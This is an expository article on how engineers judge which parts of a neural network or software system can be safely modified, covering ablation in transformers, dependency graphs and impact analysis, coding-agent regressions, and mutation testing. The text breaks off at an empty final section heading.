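# Identifying which components of a neural network or software system can be safely modified

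## What counts as a component and as a safe change

Engineers who shrink or edit a trained neural network face the same problem as programmers who inherit code whose authors have left. They have to judge, usually without fully understanding the system, which parts they can change without breaking something that people rely on.

A component is any part that someone can change on its own. It is critical if removing or altering it damages a behaviour that the system has to keep, and dispensable if its removal leaves the tested behaviour within a stated tolerance. Much of the difficulty is that two engineers who test different behaviours can reach opposite conclusions about the same component, even when both report their results correctly.

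### The parts of a network and of a program

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the start of a "residual stream", a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer that follows works on each token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into scores, which give a probability for every possible next token.

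The numbers in all these matrices are the weights, which training sets. Inside an MLP layer, the up-projection matrix and a non-linear step turn the stream into one number per neuron, the neuron's activation. The down-projection matrix turns those numbers back into a vector. In the notation of *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), the layer adds to the stream

$$\text{MLP}(r) = \sum_j a_j \, W^{\text{down}}[:,j]$$

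where $r$ is the stream, $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $W^{\text{down}}[:,j]$ is the column of the down-projection that belongs to that neuron. Deleting a neuron deletes one term of the sum, and deleting a head does much the same. *Weight Patching* (2026) accordingly takes heads and single neurons as its basic units.

The subtraction changes more than the one term in the formula, because every later component computes from the altered stream. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved that deleting a head in general changes the output of the MLP in the same layer, even when the MLP's own weights stay the same.

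Besides heads and neurons, a component can be a direction in the stream, meaning a weighted combination of its coordinates. Many researchers work with directions because the individual coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate every matrix that touches the stream and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the choice of unit is itself a hypothesis to test. They cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which experimenters could still read task variables from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that responded selectively. Somebody who checks neurons one at a time to see which are safe to change could miss information spread across a population in this way.

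The parts of a software system have names. A function is a named block of instructions that other code can call, a module is a group of related functions (often one file), and a package is a bundle of modules that other projects can install. Tests are programs that run some of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. Each comparison is called an assertion. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) counted 535,496 lines in Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and about a million assertions in its test suite. Programmers choose the boundaries between functions, modules and packages and record at least some of what each one is for, but training a neural network leaves no such record.

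### A measure, a range of inputs and a tolerance

A change is safe only with respect to something. Let $f$ be the original system, $f'$ the changed one, $m$ a measure of some behaviour on an input $x$, and $D$ the range of inputs that matters. The change is safe for that behaviour if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big|\,m(f',x) - m(f,x)\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

This means that the expected change in the measure over the inputs $D$ is at most the tolerance $\varepsilon$. For software, $m$ is often whether a test passes, and $\varepsilon$ is zero. If several behaviours matter, each needs its own inequality. A side effect is any change in behaviour that the modification was not meant to cause, and the formula detects side effects only in the behaviours that someone chose to measure. Because the formula takes an average, a change that ruins the output for one input in ten thousand and leaves the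 rest unchanged will satisfy most tolerances. Serious rare failures therefore need their own measure or a limit on the worst case.

Much published work on compressing models in effect leaves out the absolute value bars by comparing only overall accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six schemes for quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, on seven benchmarks. Up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the two kinds of flip nearly cancelled, so accuracy changed by no more than about 2%. They argue that models tend to choose wrong answers by narrow margins, so a little noise can change them. In one 4-bit version of Llama2-70b, 13.2% of the originally incorrect answers on a general-knowledge benchmark changed, compared with 5.0% of the correct ones.

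Dutta and colleagues separate capability measures, which score a model by itself, from distance measures, which compare it with the original. Two of these recur throughout the literature on modifying networks. Perplexity is a capability measure of how badly a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens, and lower is better:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

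Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. KL divergence is a distance measure. For an original distribution $P$ over next tokens and a changed distribution $Q$,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. Researchers usually average it over many positions in a text and, with natural logarithms, give it in units called nats.

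Perplexity can stay the same even when the KL divergence between two models is above zero. In a toy example, a language has only two tokens and the text is two tokens long. The original model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, so its perplexity is 2. A changed model gives the first correct token 0.8 and the second 0.3125. The product of the two probabilities is 0.25 in both models, so perplexity is still 2, but the mean KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. Dutta and colleagues make the general point that symmetric noise in a model's log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged.

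A small divergence doesn't guarantee that a change is safe either. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared two ways of deleting weights from the model Gemma-3-4B on a set of mathematics problems, at the same divergence of 0.10 nats. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Which measure to use depends on who relies on the system. A service that reuses stored answers needs the new model to agree with the old one, even where the old one was wrong, whereas a student with a mathematics problem needs the correct answer.

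### Removing, replacing, retuning and adding

People change components in four ways. They remove a component, or disable it to see what happens (called ablation in neural networks). They replace it with something else, such as a value from another input or a new implementation of the same function. They retune it by training it further or changing a setting in code. Or they leave it alone and add something beside it. Evidence that one of these changes is safe for a component does not show that the other three are.

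Khemais gives an example in which removing a component leaves a network's answer unchanged but replacing it changes the answer. Suppose the network decides between two answers by the sign of a score, and two components each contribute −½ to that score on input B, for a total of −1. Removing either one leaves a score of −½, so the answer stays the same. Replacing either one with its value on another input, A, where it contributes +1, raises the score to +½ and flips the answer. Removal measures a component's contribution on the current input, while replacement measures the difference between its contributions on two inputs. Khemais proved that neither quantity limits the size of the other.

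In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found that removing five attention heads from a Qwen model damaged its arithmetic with clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. If the head carried the instruction to add, copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards the sum. It did, but copying from another subtraction prompt pushed the model towards the sum slightly more, so the head could not serve as a replaceable "add" switch even though it mattered to the task.

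Software offers the opposite case, where removing a component would break the program but replacing it is acceptable. Sumner used Anthropic's Claude model to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Much of that code was surely critical, meaning the program would have stopped working without it. The aim was to change behaviour as little as possible, and the existing tests were the main definition of the behaviour to keep. Whether such a replacement is safe depends on the substitute at least as much as on the component. One translated passage compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice, and a second copy of Claude, assigned to look for faults, caught it.

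According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), removing a feature suggests that it is necessary on the inputs tested, while adding to it suggests that it is sufficient in a given context, perhaps by a route the model does not normally use. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers adding because the model can recover a removed feature's information from another token, so removal often understates the feature's role. However, adding pushes the network outside its usual range of activity. If adding a direction produces a behaviour, that is therefore only weak evidence that deleting the direction would end it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same objection to replacement experiments, since other pathways may be just as sufficient.

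Tests of the other kinds of change give the least support to retuning. Across 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models, Felicio found that the share of changed token choices closely followed total variation, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. The proposed explanation is that compression shifts a model's scores roughly as random noise would. There is no obvious reason why fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, would do the same, and Felicio warns that its effects "must be checked, not assumed".

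Removing the same part in two different ways can give different results. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain area disrupted song at once, while permanently destroying it caused a deficit from which the birds recovered. The sudden silencing had also disturbed downstream circuits.

### The two errors and their costs

Classifying components as critical or dispensable can go wrong in two ways, and the more conspicuous is to label a critical component safe to change. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, described one such mistake from October 2025. Automated software maintained the records that tell other machines where to find the company's DynamoDB database service. One process applied an old plan for these records over a newer one. A second process's clean-up step then deleted the old plan because it was many generations out of date, although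 it was now in use. The clean-up rule used the plan's age to determine whether anything still depended on it. The deletion removed every network address for the service's public entry point in Northern Virginia and blocked further automatic updates, so operators had to repair the records by hand. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reported that the outage affected most services in the company's most popular region.

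Mistaking a dispensable part for a critical one does less harm at any one moment than the opposite error, but no failure reveals the mistake. In a network, unneeded weights use memory and bandwidth on every run. In a codebase, faults remain in the parts that nobody dares to change. Sumner describes Bun's developers fixing crashes and memory leaks one at a time in a program whose language had, until recently, been practically impossible to change.

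More tests and a tighter tolerance make it less likely that a harmful change is judged safe, but more likely that a harmless one is rejected. How strict to be depends largely on whether the change can be undone. A programmer can restore a deleted function from version control in minutes, if someone notices the damage in time.

### A worked example: disabling every transistor in a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the removal test on a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, that reproduces all 3,510 transistors identified from photographs of the chip. They wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how the processor works. Brown (2014) had posed the question as a fable in *The tale of the neuroscientists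 and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and notices that those with faulty displays share damage to the video card. He ​concludes correctly that the card is necessary for video, but this doesn't explain how the computer works.

Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. They then tried to start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. A game passed if the system drew the first frame.

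| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The two middle rows hold 386 transistors that are needed for some games but not others. If the experimenters had tested only one game, picked at random, they would on average have listed about 191 of these as dispensable (124 of the 186 and about 67 of the 200), although each is needed for at least one other game. These 191 would have made up about a ninth of the dispensable list.

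Testing three games does not show that the remaining 1,565 transistors are dispensable. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so a transistor that matters only after the first frame would count as dispensable. The result also applies to only one kind of change. Forcing the same transistors off might have made a different set appear dispensable.

Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, but no transistor is specialised for a game. The transistors implement small general-purpose functions, such as adding binary digits, so Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". A transistor's importance to Donkey Kong is only indirect evidence of what it does, and they thought the pattern unlikely to carry over to other games. They expected better results from experiments that made the processor repeat a single operation.

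*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the failure to the lack of a prior theory of which structures do what, and makes the same criticism of current research on the insides of AI models. The criticism is fair if the goal is explanation, but it has less force for someone who only wants to modify the chip. An engineer can establish that forcing a certain transistor on keeps Donkey Kong from starting without knowing anything about adders. Theory becomes useful for predicting the effect on programs that were not tested. An engineer who knows that a transistor is part of an adder can expect trouble in any program that relies on that adder, whereas the counts alone are little help in predicting how a fourth game would run without one of the 386 transistors.

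## Tracing what depends on a component

In source code, a function usually has to name another function to use it, so tools can often work out what depends on a component by reading the code. They record these uses in a dependency graph, with arrows from each component to the components it uses. A tool can then follow the arrows backwards from a function to find its impact set, the components that the tool predicts a change to the function will affect.

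### Building the graph and walking it backwards

The tool first parses each file into a tree of definitions and the statements inside them. Every function, class and file becomes a node. The tool then lists the names each function calls. Several functions may share a name, so it checks which modules the file imports to work out which function each call refers to. Each call it can resolve becomes an arrow. Imports add arrows between files, and inheritance adds arrows between classes, since a class that inherits code from another can break when that code changes. The tool also links tests to the code they exercise, either by following the calls in each test or by matching file names, such as `test_cart.py` for `cart.py`.

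Suppose the code of an online shop has seven functions:

| Function | Uses | Direct dependents | Total dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| `round_cents` | nothing | 1 | 5 |
| `format_date` | nothing | 2 | 3 |
| `price_item` | `round_cents` | 3 | 4 |
| `cart_total` | `price_item` | 1 | 1 |
| `invoice` | `price_item`, `format_date` | 1 | 1 |
| `refund` | `price_item`, `format_date` | 0 | 0 |
| `checkout` | `cart_total`, `invoice` | 0 | 0 |

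Suppose a programmer wants to change `round_cents`, and a tool traces which functions depend on it. Only `price_item` uses `round_cents`. `cart_total`, `invoice` and `refund` use `price_item`, and `checkout` uses `cart_total` and `invoice`. Nothing uses `checkout` or `refund`, so the search stops with five functions in the impact set, which is the set of functions the change could affect. The tool records the functions it has visited, so it counts `checkout` once although two paths lead there, and it doesn't run forever when functions call each other in a circle.

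`round_cents` has fewer direct dependents than `format_date` but more total dependents, so it looks safer to change only if indirect dependents are ignored. Published packages with more total dependents also tend to be more widely installed. The total includes every component that a change could affect, but a particular change may affect fewer. For example, a faster `round_cents` that returns the same results should affect none of its five dependents.

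### How often the prediction is right

Static analysis can build a dependency graph from the program's text. The graph covers code that rarely runs, but it also includes calls that never happen in practice. Dynamic tracing runs the program, usually on its tests, and records which functions called each other or used the same data. It finds only the dependencies that occur during that run.

Program slicing traces dependencies between individual statements. A forward slice contains every statement that a given value can influence, and a backward slice contains every statement that can influence it. Suppose `invoice` calls `format_date` to print the date in its heading and returns only the total to `checkout`. The call graph puts `checkout` in the impact set of `format_date`. A forward slice from the date includes the heading but not the total, so it leaves out `checkout`. Tools can compute slices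 from the source code or from a recorded run.

Researchers score these methods by precision and recall. If $C$ is the predicted impact set and $A$ is the set of components really affected, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}$$

Low precision wastes the programmer's time on false alarms, while low recall means that some damage comes without warning.

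Musco, Monperrus and Preux (2016), in *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing*, planted about 17,000 small faults in ten Java projects and compared the tests that failed with those predicted by each of four call graphs. Adding inheritance to a basic graph of calls raised the share of faults with no missed test by about 15 percentage points on average, and adding shared data fields raised it by about 5 more, but each addition lowered precision. The basic graph gave the best balance of precision and recall more often than any other, although results varied widely between projects. For faults in comparisons such as `<`, the basic graph had 67% precision and 94% recall on the Apache Commons Lang library. On Google's Gson, it had only 43% precision and 58% recall for such faults, and adding inheritance raised recall to 94% but cut precision to 17%.

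The figures are lower for real changes. In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) examined 263 bug fixes in 22 Java projects and labelled each piece of changed code as part of the fix, a consequence of it, or unrelated. They then tested how well a tool could predict the consequences from the fix. Using direct static links, the tool had 15.8% precision and 23.5% recall. When three language-model agents revised its predictions using the bug report, both figures rose to about 33%.

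Part of the gap comes from how "affected" is defined. A planted fault in `round_cents` might make the tests of all its callers fail, but most callers need no edit after a correct change to it. Some consequences were new methods, which a graph of the old code can't contain. The study's labellers also disagreed about which code was affected. When pairs of them marked the same fixes, their sets of affected code overlapped by only 51% on average.

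| Method | What counted as affected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call graph (Musco and colleagues, Gson, comparison faults) | Tests that failed | 43% | 58% |
| The same graph with inheritance | Tests that failed | 17% | 94% |
| Direct static links (Stengg and colleagues) | Code changed as a consequence | 15.8% | 23.5% |
| Static links revised by three agents | Code changed as a consequence | 32.9% | 33.8% |

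*Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026) tested dynamic tracing on 50 past changes in ten applications. Two investigators decided which functions a careful programmer should inspect after each change. Of the first five functions that tracing suggested for each change, 71% were on the investigators' list, but only 32% of the first sixty were. The study did not measure recall, so it doesn't show how many relevant functions tracing missed.

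There is less evidence on slicing. *Evaluating Heuristics for Iterative Impact Analysis* (2019) notes slicing's reputation for high recall, but cites a study that found very low recall when measured by whole classes. *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis* (Yan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) states that methods using program graphs or slicing tend to produce very large impact sets. Both can be true, because a long list of statements linked by data may still omit a class that programmers had to edit for another reason.

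Some tracing tools can also be slow or unable to process large applications. Musco and colleagues needed more than four days to build statement-level graphs for their ten projects with one tool, whereas their own call graphs took at most 11 seconds each. *Focused Dynamic Slicing for Large Applications using an Abstract Memory-Model* (2022) could not compare its results with those of other slicers on large applications, because the other slicers could not process those applications.

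### Dependencies that leave no arrow

Many programs choose what to run by looking up a name while they are running, a technique known as reflection. A dependency graph can miss connections made this way. Suppose `refund` has no dependents in the shop's graph, but a nightly job reads the word "refund" from a settings file and runs whichever function has that name. Deleting `refund` would stop the job.

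Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness*, compared static call graphs from three widely used Java tools with calls recorded at run time, and examined 1,459 calls that the static graphs lacked. In one example, a program stored a class name in a variable and loaded the class on the next line. The tool OPAL missed the resulting calls because it resolved such names only when they appeared as constants. The tools don't report these omissions, so a user can't tell whether a graph is complete. The researchers therefore had language-model agents find the causes and insert warnings into the tools. On programs not used to develop them, the warnings flagged 74–92% of the omissions. The problem is also common in Android apps. A comparison cited in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) found run-time calls missing from the static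 graphs of 62 out of 92 apps.

Configuration also hides dependencies. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a single timeout in a settings file that affects a pool of database connections, a load balancer and a circuit breaker (which cuts off failing services), each in a different module. Even a graph that includes settings may be too coarse. Code graphs record a lookup table as one item, although a behaviour may depend on a single entry in it (*EA-Graph*, 2026).

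Programs can depend on each other through a shared data format without ever calling each other. If one program writes orders to a file and another reads them, renaming a field in the first breaks the second. A similar dependency arises within a single program when code converts an object to bytes for storage and rebuilds it later. *Seneca* (2023) cites studies that found this practice widespread but poorly supported by call-graph tools. The two processes in the AWS outage of October 2025 also affected each other through stored plans rather than calls.

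The hardest users to trace are outside the codebase. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody who depends on it, whether or not it is documented. Suppose `checkout` happens to list items in the order the customer added them. A warehouse script may rely on this order, and no analysis of the shop's own code will find that script.

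*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a research review, found that bug fixes account for the smallest share of breaking changes but still break programs that relied on the faulty behaviour. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites two further studies. In one, behaviour changes made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that maintainers had marked in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. In the other, changes to default settings, which leave function names and the dependency graph unchanged, affected 35% of the programs examined that use the machine-learning library Scikit-Learn.

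### Files that change together

A project's history can reveal some of these hidden links. If programmers have repeatedly had to edit two files or functions in the same commit (a saved set of changes), there is probably a reason, even if neither uses the other. For a changed function $a$ and a candidate $b$, the usual measure is

$$\text{confidence}(a \rightarrow b) = \frac{\text{commits that changed both } a \text{ and } b}{\text{commits that changed } a}$$

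If 40 past commits changed the function that writes the order file, and 30 of those also changed the function that reads it, then a change to the first function predicts a change to the second with a confidence of 0.75. A programmer about to edit the first function should also look at the second.

Tavakoli and Alimadadi compared a more elaborate version of this method with dynamic tracing. Of the relevant functions in the first sixty suggestions of either method, 41.7% came from history alone, 35.5% from tracing alone, and 22.0% from both. The functions found only through history included near-copies of the same logic and code that shared a database, file, web address, event name or error code. Some were ordinary dependencies in code that the tests had never run.

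Co-change also produces false alarms, because programmers often put unrelated edits in one commit, and functions that once depended on each other may no longer do so. To reduce the noise, the researchers ignored commits that touched more than 30 files, which tend to be housekeeping. Of the first five suggestions from history, 49% were relevant, compared with 71% for tracing, but history did better over sixty suggestions (41% against 32%). A ranking that merged the two did not have the best average precision at any of the three list lengths tested. A programmer with time for only a few checks should probably start with the traced dependencies and use the history as a second list.

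### Giving the graph to a coding agent

Language-model agents now make many changes to code, and these changes often break something else. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests on the same codebase. For every model, the most common first failure was a regression, meaning that a change broke behaviour that had worked before. In 1,111 of the 1,251 regressions that made a protected test fail, the test came from an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken behaviour it had implemented itself in a conversation it could no longer access.

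*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tried to prevent such damage by telling the agent which tests were at risk. The tool, released in March 2026, builds a graph of Python code with four kinds of node (files, functions, classes and tests) and five kinds of arrow (containment, calls, imports, inheritance and links from tests to code). It links tests to code mainly by file name and breaks ties by choosing the nearest directory.

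For a changed file, the tool scores each test by the kind of link that leads to it:

$$\text{score} = 0.7\,w + 0.3\,c$$

Here $w$ is a weight for the kind of link and $c$ is the tool's confidence in that link. A test that directly exercises the changed code has $w = 0.95$ and $c = 1$, which gives a score of 0.965. A test that reaches the code through a chain of one to three calls scores 0.658, and a test whose file only imports the changed file scores 0.485. By default the tool selects up to 50 tests.

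The agent gets a plain text file that maps source files to test files, rather than the graph itself. It also gets 20 lines of instructions: fix the bug, search the file for related tests, run them and repair any failures.

The main experiment used the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. Each task includes tests that should start passing after the fix and tests that already passed and should still pass. The researchers ran a compressed version of the Qwen3-Coder 30B model on consumer hardware, with up to 15 minutes per task. They compared a default prompt, a prompt with instructions to write tests first, and a prompt with both those instructions and the map.

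| | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks with a patch | 86% | 75% | 74% |
| Previously passing tests checked | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Of these, broken | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The share of broken tests fell by 70%, but the share of patches that broke something did not fall. Alonso and colleagues prefer the count of broken tests because it reflects severity, but that count depends heavily on a few severe failures. On one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the default agent broke all 322 tests and the agent with the map broke 12. On another Astropy task, the default agent broke all 80 tests and the agent with the map submitted no patch. Without these two tasks, the totals are 160 broken tests under the default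 prompt and 143 with the map, or about 1.8% and 1.7% of the tests checked. It is also unclear whether the map caused the improvement on the larger task, since the agent with only test-first instructions broke just 4 of the 322 tests.

The poor result for test-first instructions has the same weakness, because three tasks from the web framework Django produced 603 of the 799 failures. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests and recommend repeating the experiment on all 500 tasks. In a follow-up on 25 tasks with another small model and agent, the agent fixed eight bugs with the map and six without it. It broke no tests either way, so the follow-up can't show whether the map prevents regressions.

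Other work from 2026 suggests why showing an agent the map might help. An agent reading a function can see what the function calls, but must search the whole codebase to find what calls it. For 93% of functions in *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026), a language model correctly listed everything the function used, which the paper attributes partly to not having to trace callers. Agents also seldom ask what a change would affect. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) gave several agents a searchable code graph, which they used on at least 74% of tasks. Most of their queries fetched source code, and at most 2.6% concerned the impact of a change.

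Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by writing each function's callers and other links into the code as comments, where the agent would come across them anyway. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, was then slightly better at finding the functions that needed editing (by 2.2 percentage points), and its results varied about half as much from run to run.

Warnings lose their value if nearly every change triggers one. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) checked 1,455 attempts by language models to tidy Java files without altering their behaviour. Its rules rated 93.8% as high risk because of changes to interfaces or dependencies, but found a broken caller in only 7.3%. Of the 65 attempts with conclusive test results, 60 passed, and 50 of those had been rated high risk.

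### Weights that have to go together

Parts of a neural network also depend on each other through the sizes of their matrices. To make a network smaller and faster, engineers delete whole rows and columns from its matrices. Two matrices can multiply only if their sizes match, so a deletion in one forces deletions elsewhere. Engineers once worked out these matching deletions by hand for each design. Fang, Ma and colleagues automated this in *DepGraph* (2023).

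One method for tracing dependencies treats the input and output of each layer as separate nodes. It links each layer's output to the input of any layer that receives it. It also links a layer's own input and output if deleting an entry from one requires deleting the same entry from the other. This is true of a layer that adds two vectors, but not of a matrix multiplication, whose rows and columns can be removed independently. Nodes connected by a chain of links form a group, and deleting an entry from one node requires deleting the matching entry from every other node in the group.

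Deleting a single MLP neuron from a transformer removes one row of the up-projection and the matching column of the down-projection. If the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, that is 8,192 weights plus any bias, all in one layer. Deleting one coordinate of the residual stream removes many more weights, because every layer reads and writes that coordinate. These weights are in the matrix that first turns tokens into vectors, every attention and MLP layer, and the final matrix that scores the next token.

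Removing a complete group guarantees only that the smaller network will run. Its outputs may be useless even though all the shapes fit. The nearest equivalent in software is a program that still compiles after someone has deleted a function and every call to it.

### Why the wiring reveals little about function

If one traces a transformer's wiring the way one walks a call graph backwards, nearly always all later components turn out to depend on a given attention head, because every later layer reads the residual stream. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, each head can pass information directly to an average of 66 later heads. By comparison, the basic call graphs of Musco and colleagues had about two arrows per method.

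The residual stream resembles a global variable that every function in a program can read and overwrite. An impact set based on the wiring has perfect recall because it includes every component downstream of a head, but it can't separate the components that use the head's output from those that don't. Musco and colleagues write that a prediction that includes everything is complete but meaningless.

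The weights help narrow down which later components depend on an earlier one. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrix with which one component writes to the residual stream by the matrix with which a later component reads from it. A large product means that the later component can readily read what the earlier one wrote. It may still rarely do so, because an attention head's choice of which tokens to read depends on the input, and a layer in between may have cancelled what was written. A product of zero doesn't establish independence either, because a layer in between can copy the information into a direction that the later component does read. Most transformers also rescale the whole stream before each layer reads it, so deleting one head slightly changes the size of everything that later layers receive.

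## Breaking code on purpose to see what fails

A dependency graph lists what a change could affect. To find the actual effects, a programmer can alter or delete a piece of code, run the tests and see which ones fail. A failed test shows that the piece is critical to the behaviour the test checks, but the result is much harder to interpret if every test passes.

### Three mutants of one function

Mutation testing is a systematic version of this experiment. A tool makes one small change to a program, such as replacing `+` with `-`, and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. The mutant is "killed" if any test fails and "survives" if they all pass. The tool then repeats the process with a different change to the original code. The faults that Musco and colleagues planted to check their call graphs were mutants.

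Suppose the online shop charges €2 per kilogram for delivery, up to a maximum of €20:

```python
def delivery_fee(kilos):
    fee = 2 * kilos
    if fee > 20:
        fee = 20
    return fee
```

The function has two tests, which together run every line. One checks that the fee for 3 kilos is €6, and the other checks only that the fee for 30 kilos is above zero.

| Change | Effect on the tests | Outcome |
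|---|---|---|
| `2 * kilos` becomes `2 + kilos` | The fee for 3 kilos is €5 instead of €6 | Killed |
| `fee = 20` becomes `fee = 25` | The fee for 30 kilos is €25, which is still above zero | Survives |
| `fee > 20` becomes `fee >= 20` | None | Survives |

The mutant with `fee = 25` overcharges customers with heavy parcels, and a test that the fee for 30 kilos is exactly €20 would kill it. No test could kill the mutant with `>=`, because it only treats a fee of exactly €20 differently, and it sets that fee to €20. Testers call this an equivalent mutant because it behaves the same as the original for every input.

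The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Here it is one in three, or one in two if the equivalent mutant is excluded. No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent.

Testers use the mutation score to judge the tests, so they treat any surviving mutant that isn't equivalent to the original code as a gap in the tests. According to *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023), this relies on the assumptions that programmers mostly make small mistakes and that tests able to detect simple faults will also detect most complex ones. A programmer who wants to know whether code is safe to change might instead read a surviving mutant as evidence that it is, but survival alone doesn't show whether the code is safe to change or the tests missed a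 fault.

### Methods that can lose their whole body

Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, made a much larger change by deleting the entire body of a method (a function that belongs to a class) and then running the tests. If the method had to return a value, they made it return a constant, such as 0 and then 1 for a whole number. They called a method pseudo-tested if the tests ran it but none failed under any of these changes. The term comes from Niedermayr and colleagues, who had found rates of pseudo-tested methods from 6% to 53% in an earlier set of projects.

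The new study covered 21 Java projects. Excluding trivial and deprecated methods, the projects' tests ran 28,808 methods, and 2,540 of them (9%) were pseudo-tested. Every project had some. The rate was about 7% or less in 14 projects but reached 46% in SCIFIO, a library for scientific images. Most of SCIFIO's pseudo-tested methods were in one class that adds descriptive data to medical images, and no test checked that data.

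Some tests still passed after the researchers removed the code inside a method they ran. One class in the Apache Commons IO library copies data to two outputs, and its test compared the outputs with each other. When the researchers emptied the method that writes the data, both outputs were empty and therefore equal. In SAT4J, which solves logic problems, 68 tests ran a method called `learn`, and all of them passed without it. The method is critical for the solver's speed, but the tests checked only the answers. The lead developer added a harder test in which the optimisation made a difference.

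The researchers also went through 101 pseudo-tested methods with the lead developers of three projects, who thought that only 30 deserved more testing. The other 71 included generated code, debugging messages and rarely used features. These weren't necessarily safe to delete, since the developers were asked only whether to spend time testing them, and someone may still need the debugging messages.

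Tests that pass when a method's whole body is removed may still fail after a smaller change to it. In the web-page parser jsoup, a standard tool made 69 small mutants of one pseudo-tested method, and the tests caught them all because each one crashed the program. Removing the whole body caused no crash, and the tests passed. *Mind the Gap* (2023) found that the reverse can happen in well-tested files, where the tests look more than adequate when judged by body removal but still miss smaller mutants.

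### Random changes that pass every test

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues treated survival as a property of the program. They defined mutational robustness as the share of random changes after which a program still compiles and passes its tests:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{mutants that compile and pass every test}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

Researchers randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of 22 programs, in both the source code and the compiler's low-level output, changing only code that the tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions passed every test. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

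Weak tests are the obvious explanation for why so many variants survive, and Schulte and colleagues tried to rule it out. In four small sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction, an average of 26.7% of variants still passed. The average was 29.8% for four programs from a testing benchmark, most of them with thousands of tests each, and 43.7% for ordinary working software. The researchers also examined 35 surviving variants of a bubble sort by hand and judged them all correct. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't matter, and most of the rest did redundant work. At most six could have been equivalent to the original. The researchers argue that tests written to reject the other 29 would reject correct programs, and they conclude that robustness is inherent in software.

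The argument is convincing for bubble sort but weaker for the larger programs, because nobody classified their surviving variants. The share of variants that survive also depends on the tests. For bubble sort, 84.8% passed when they only had to compile and run without crashing, compared with about 27% under the full tests. For the low-level code of the audio encoder oggenc, robustness was 22.1% with one set of tests and 72.3% with another, although part of that gap may arise because the two sets run different code. Even variants that are harmless according to the specification can cause problems in use, since by Hyrum's law somebody's script may depend on the original spacing.

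### What to check when nothing fails

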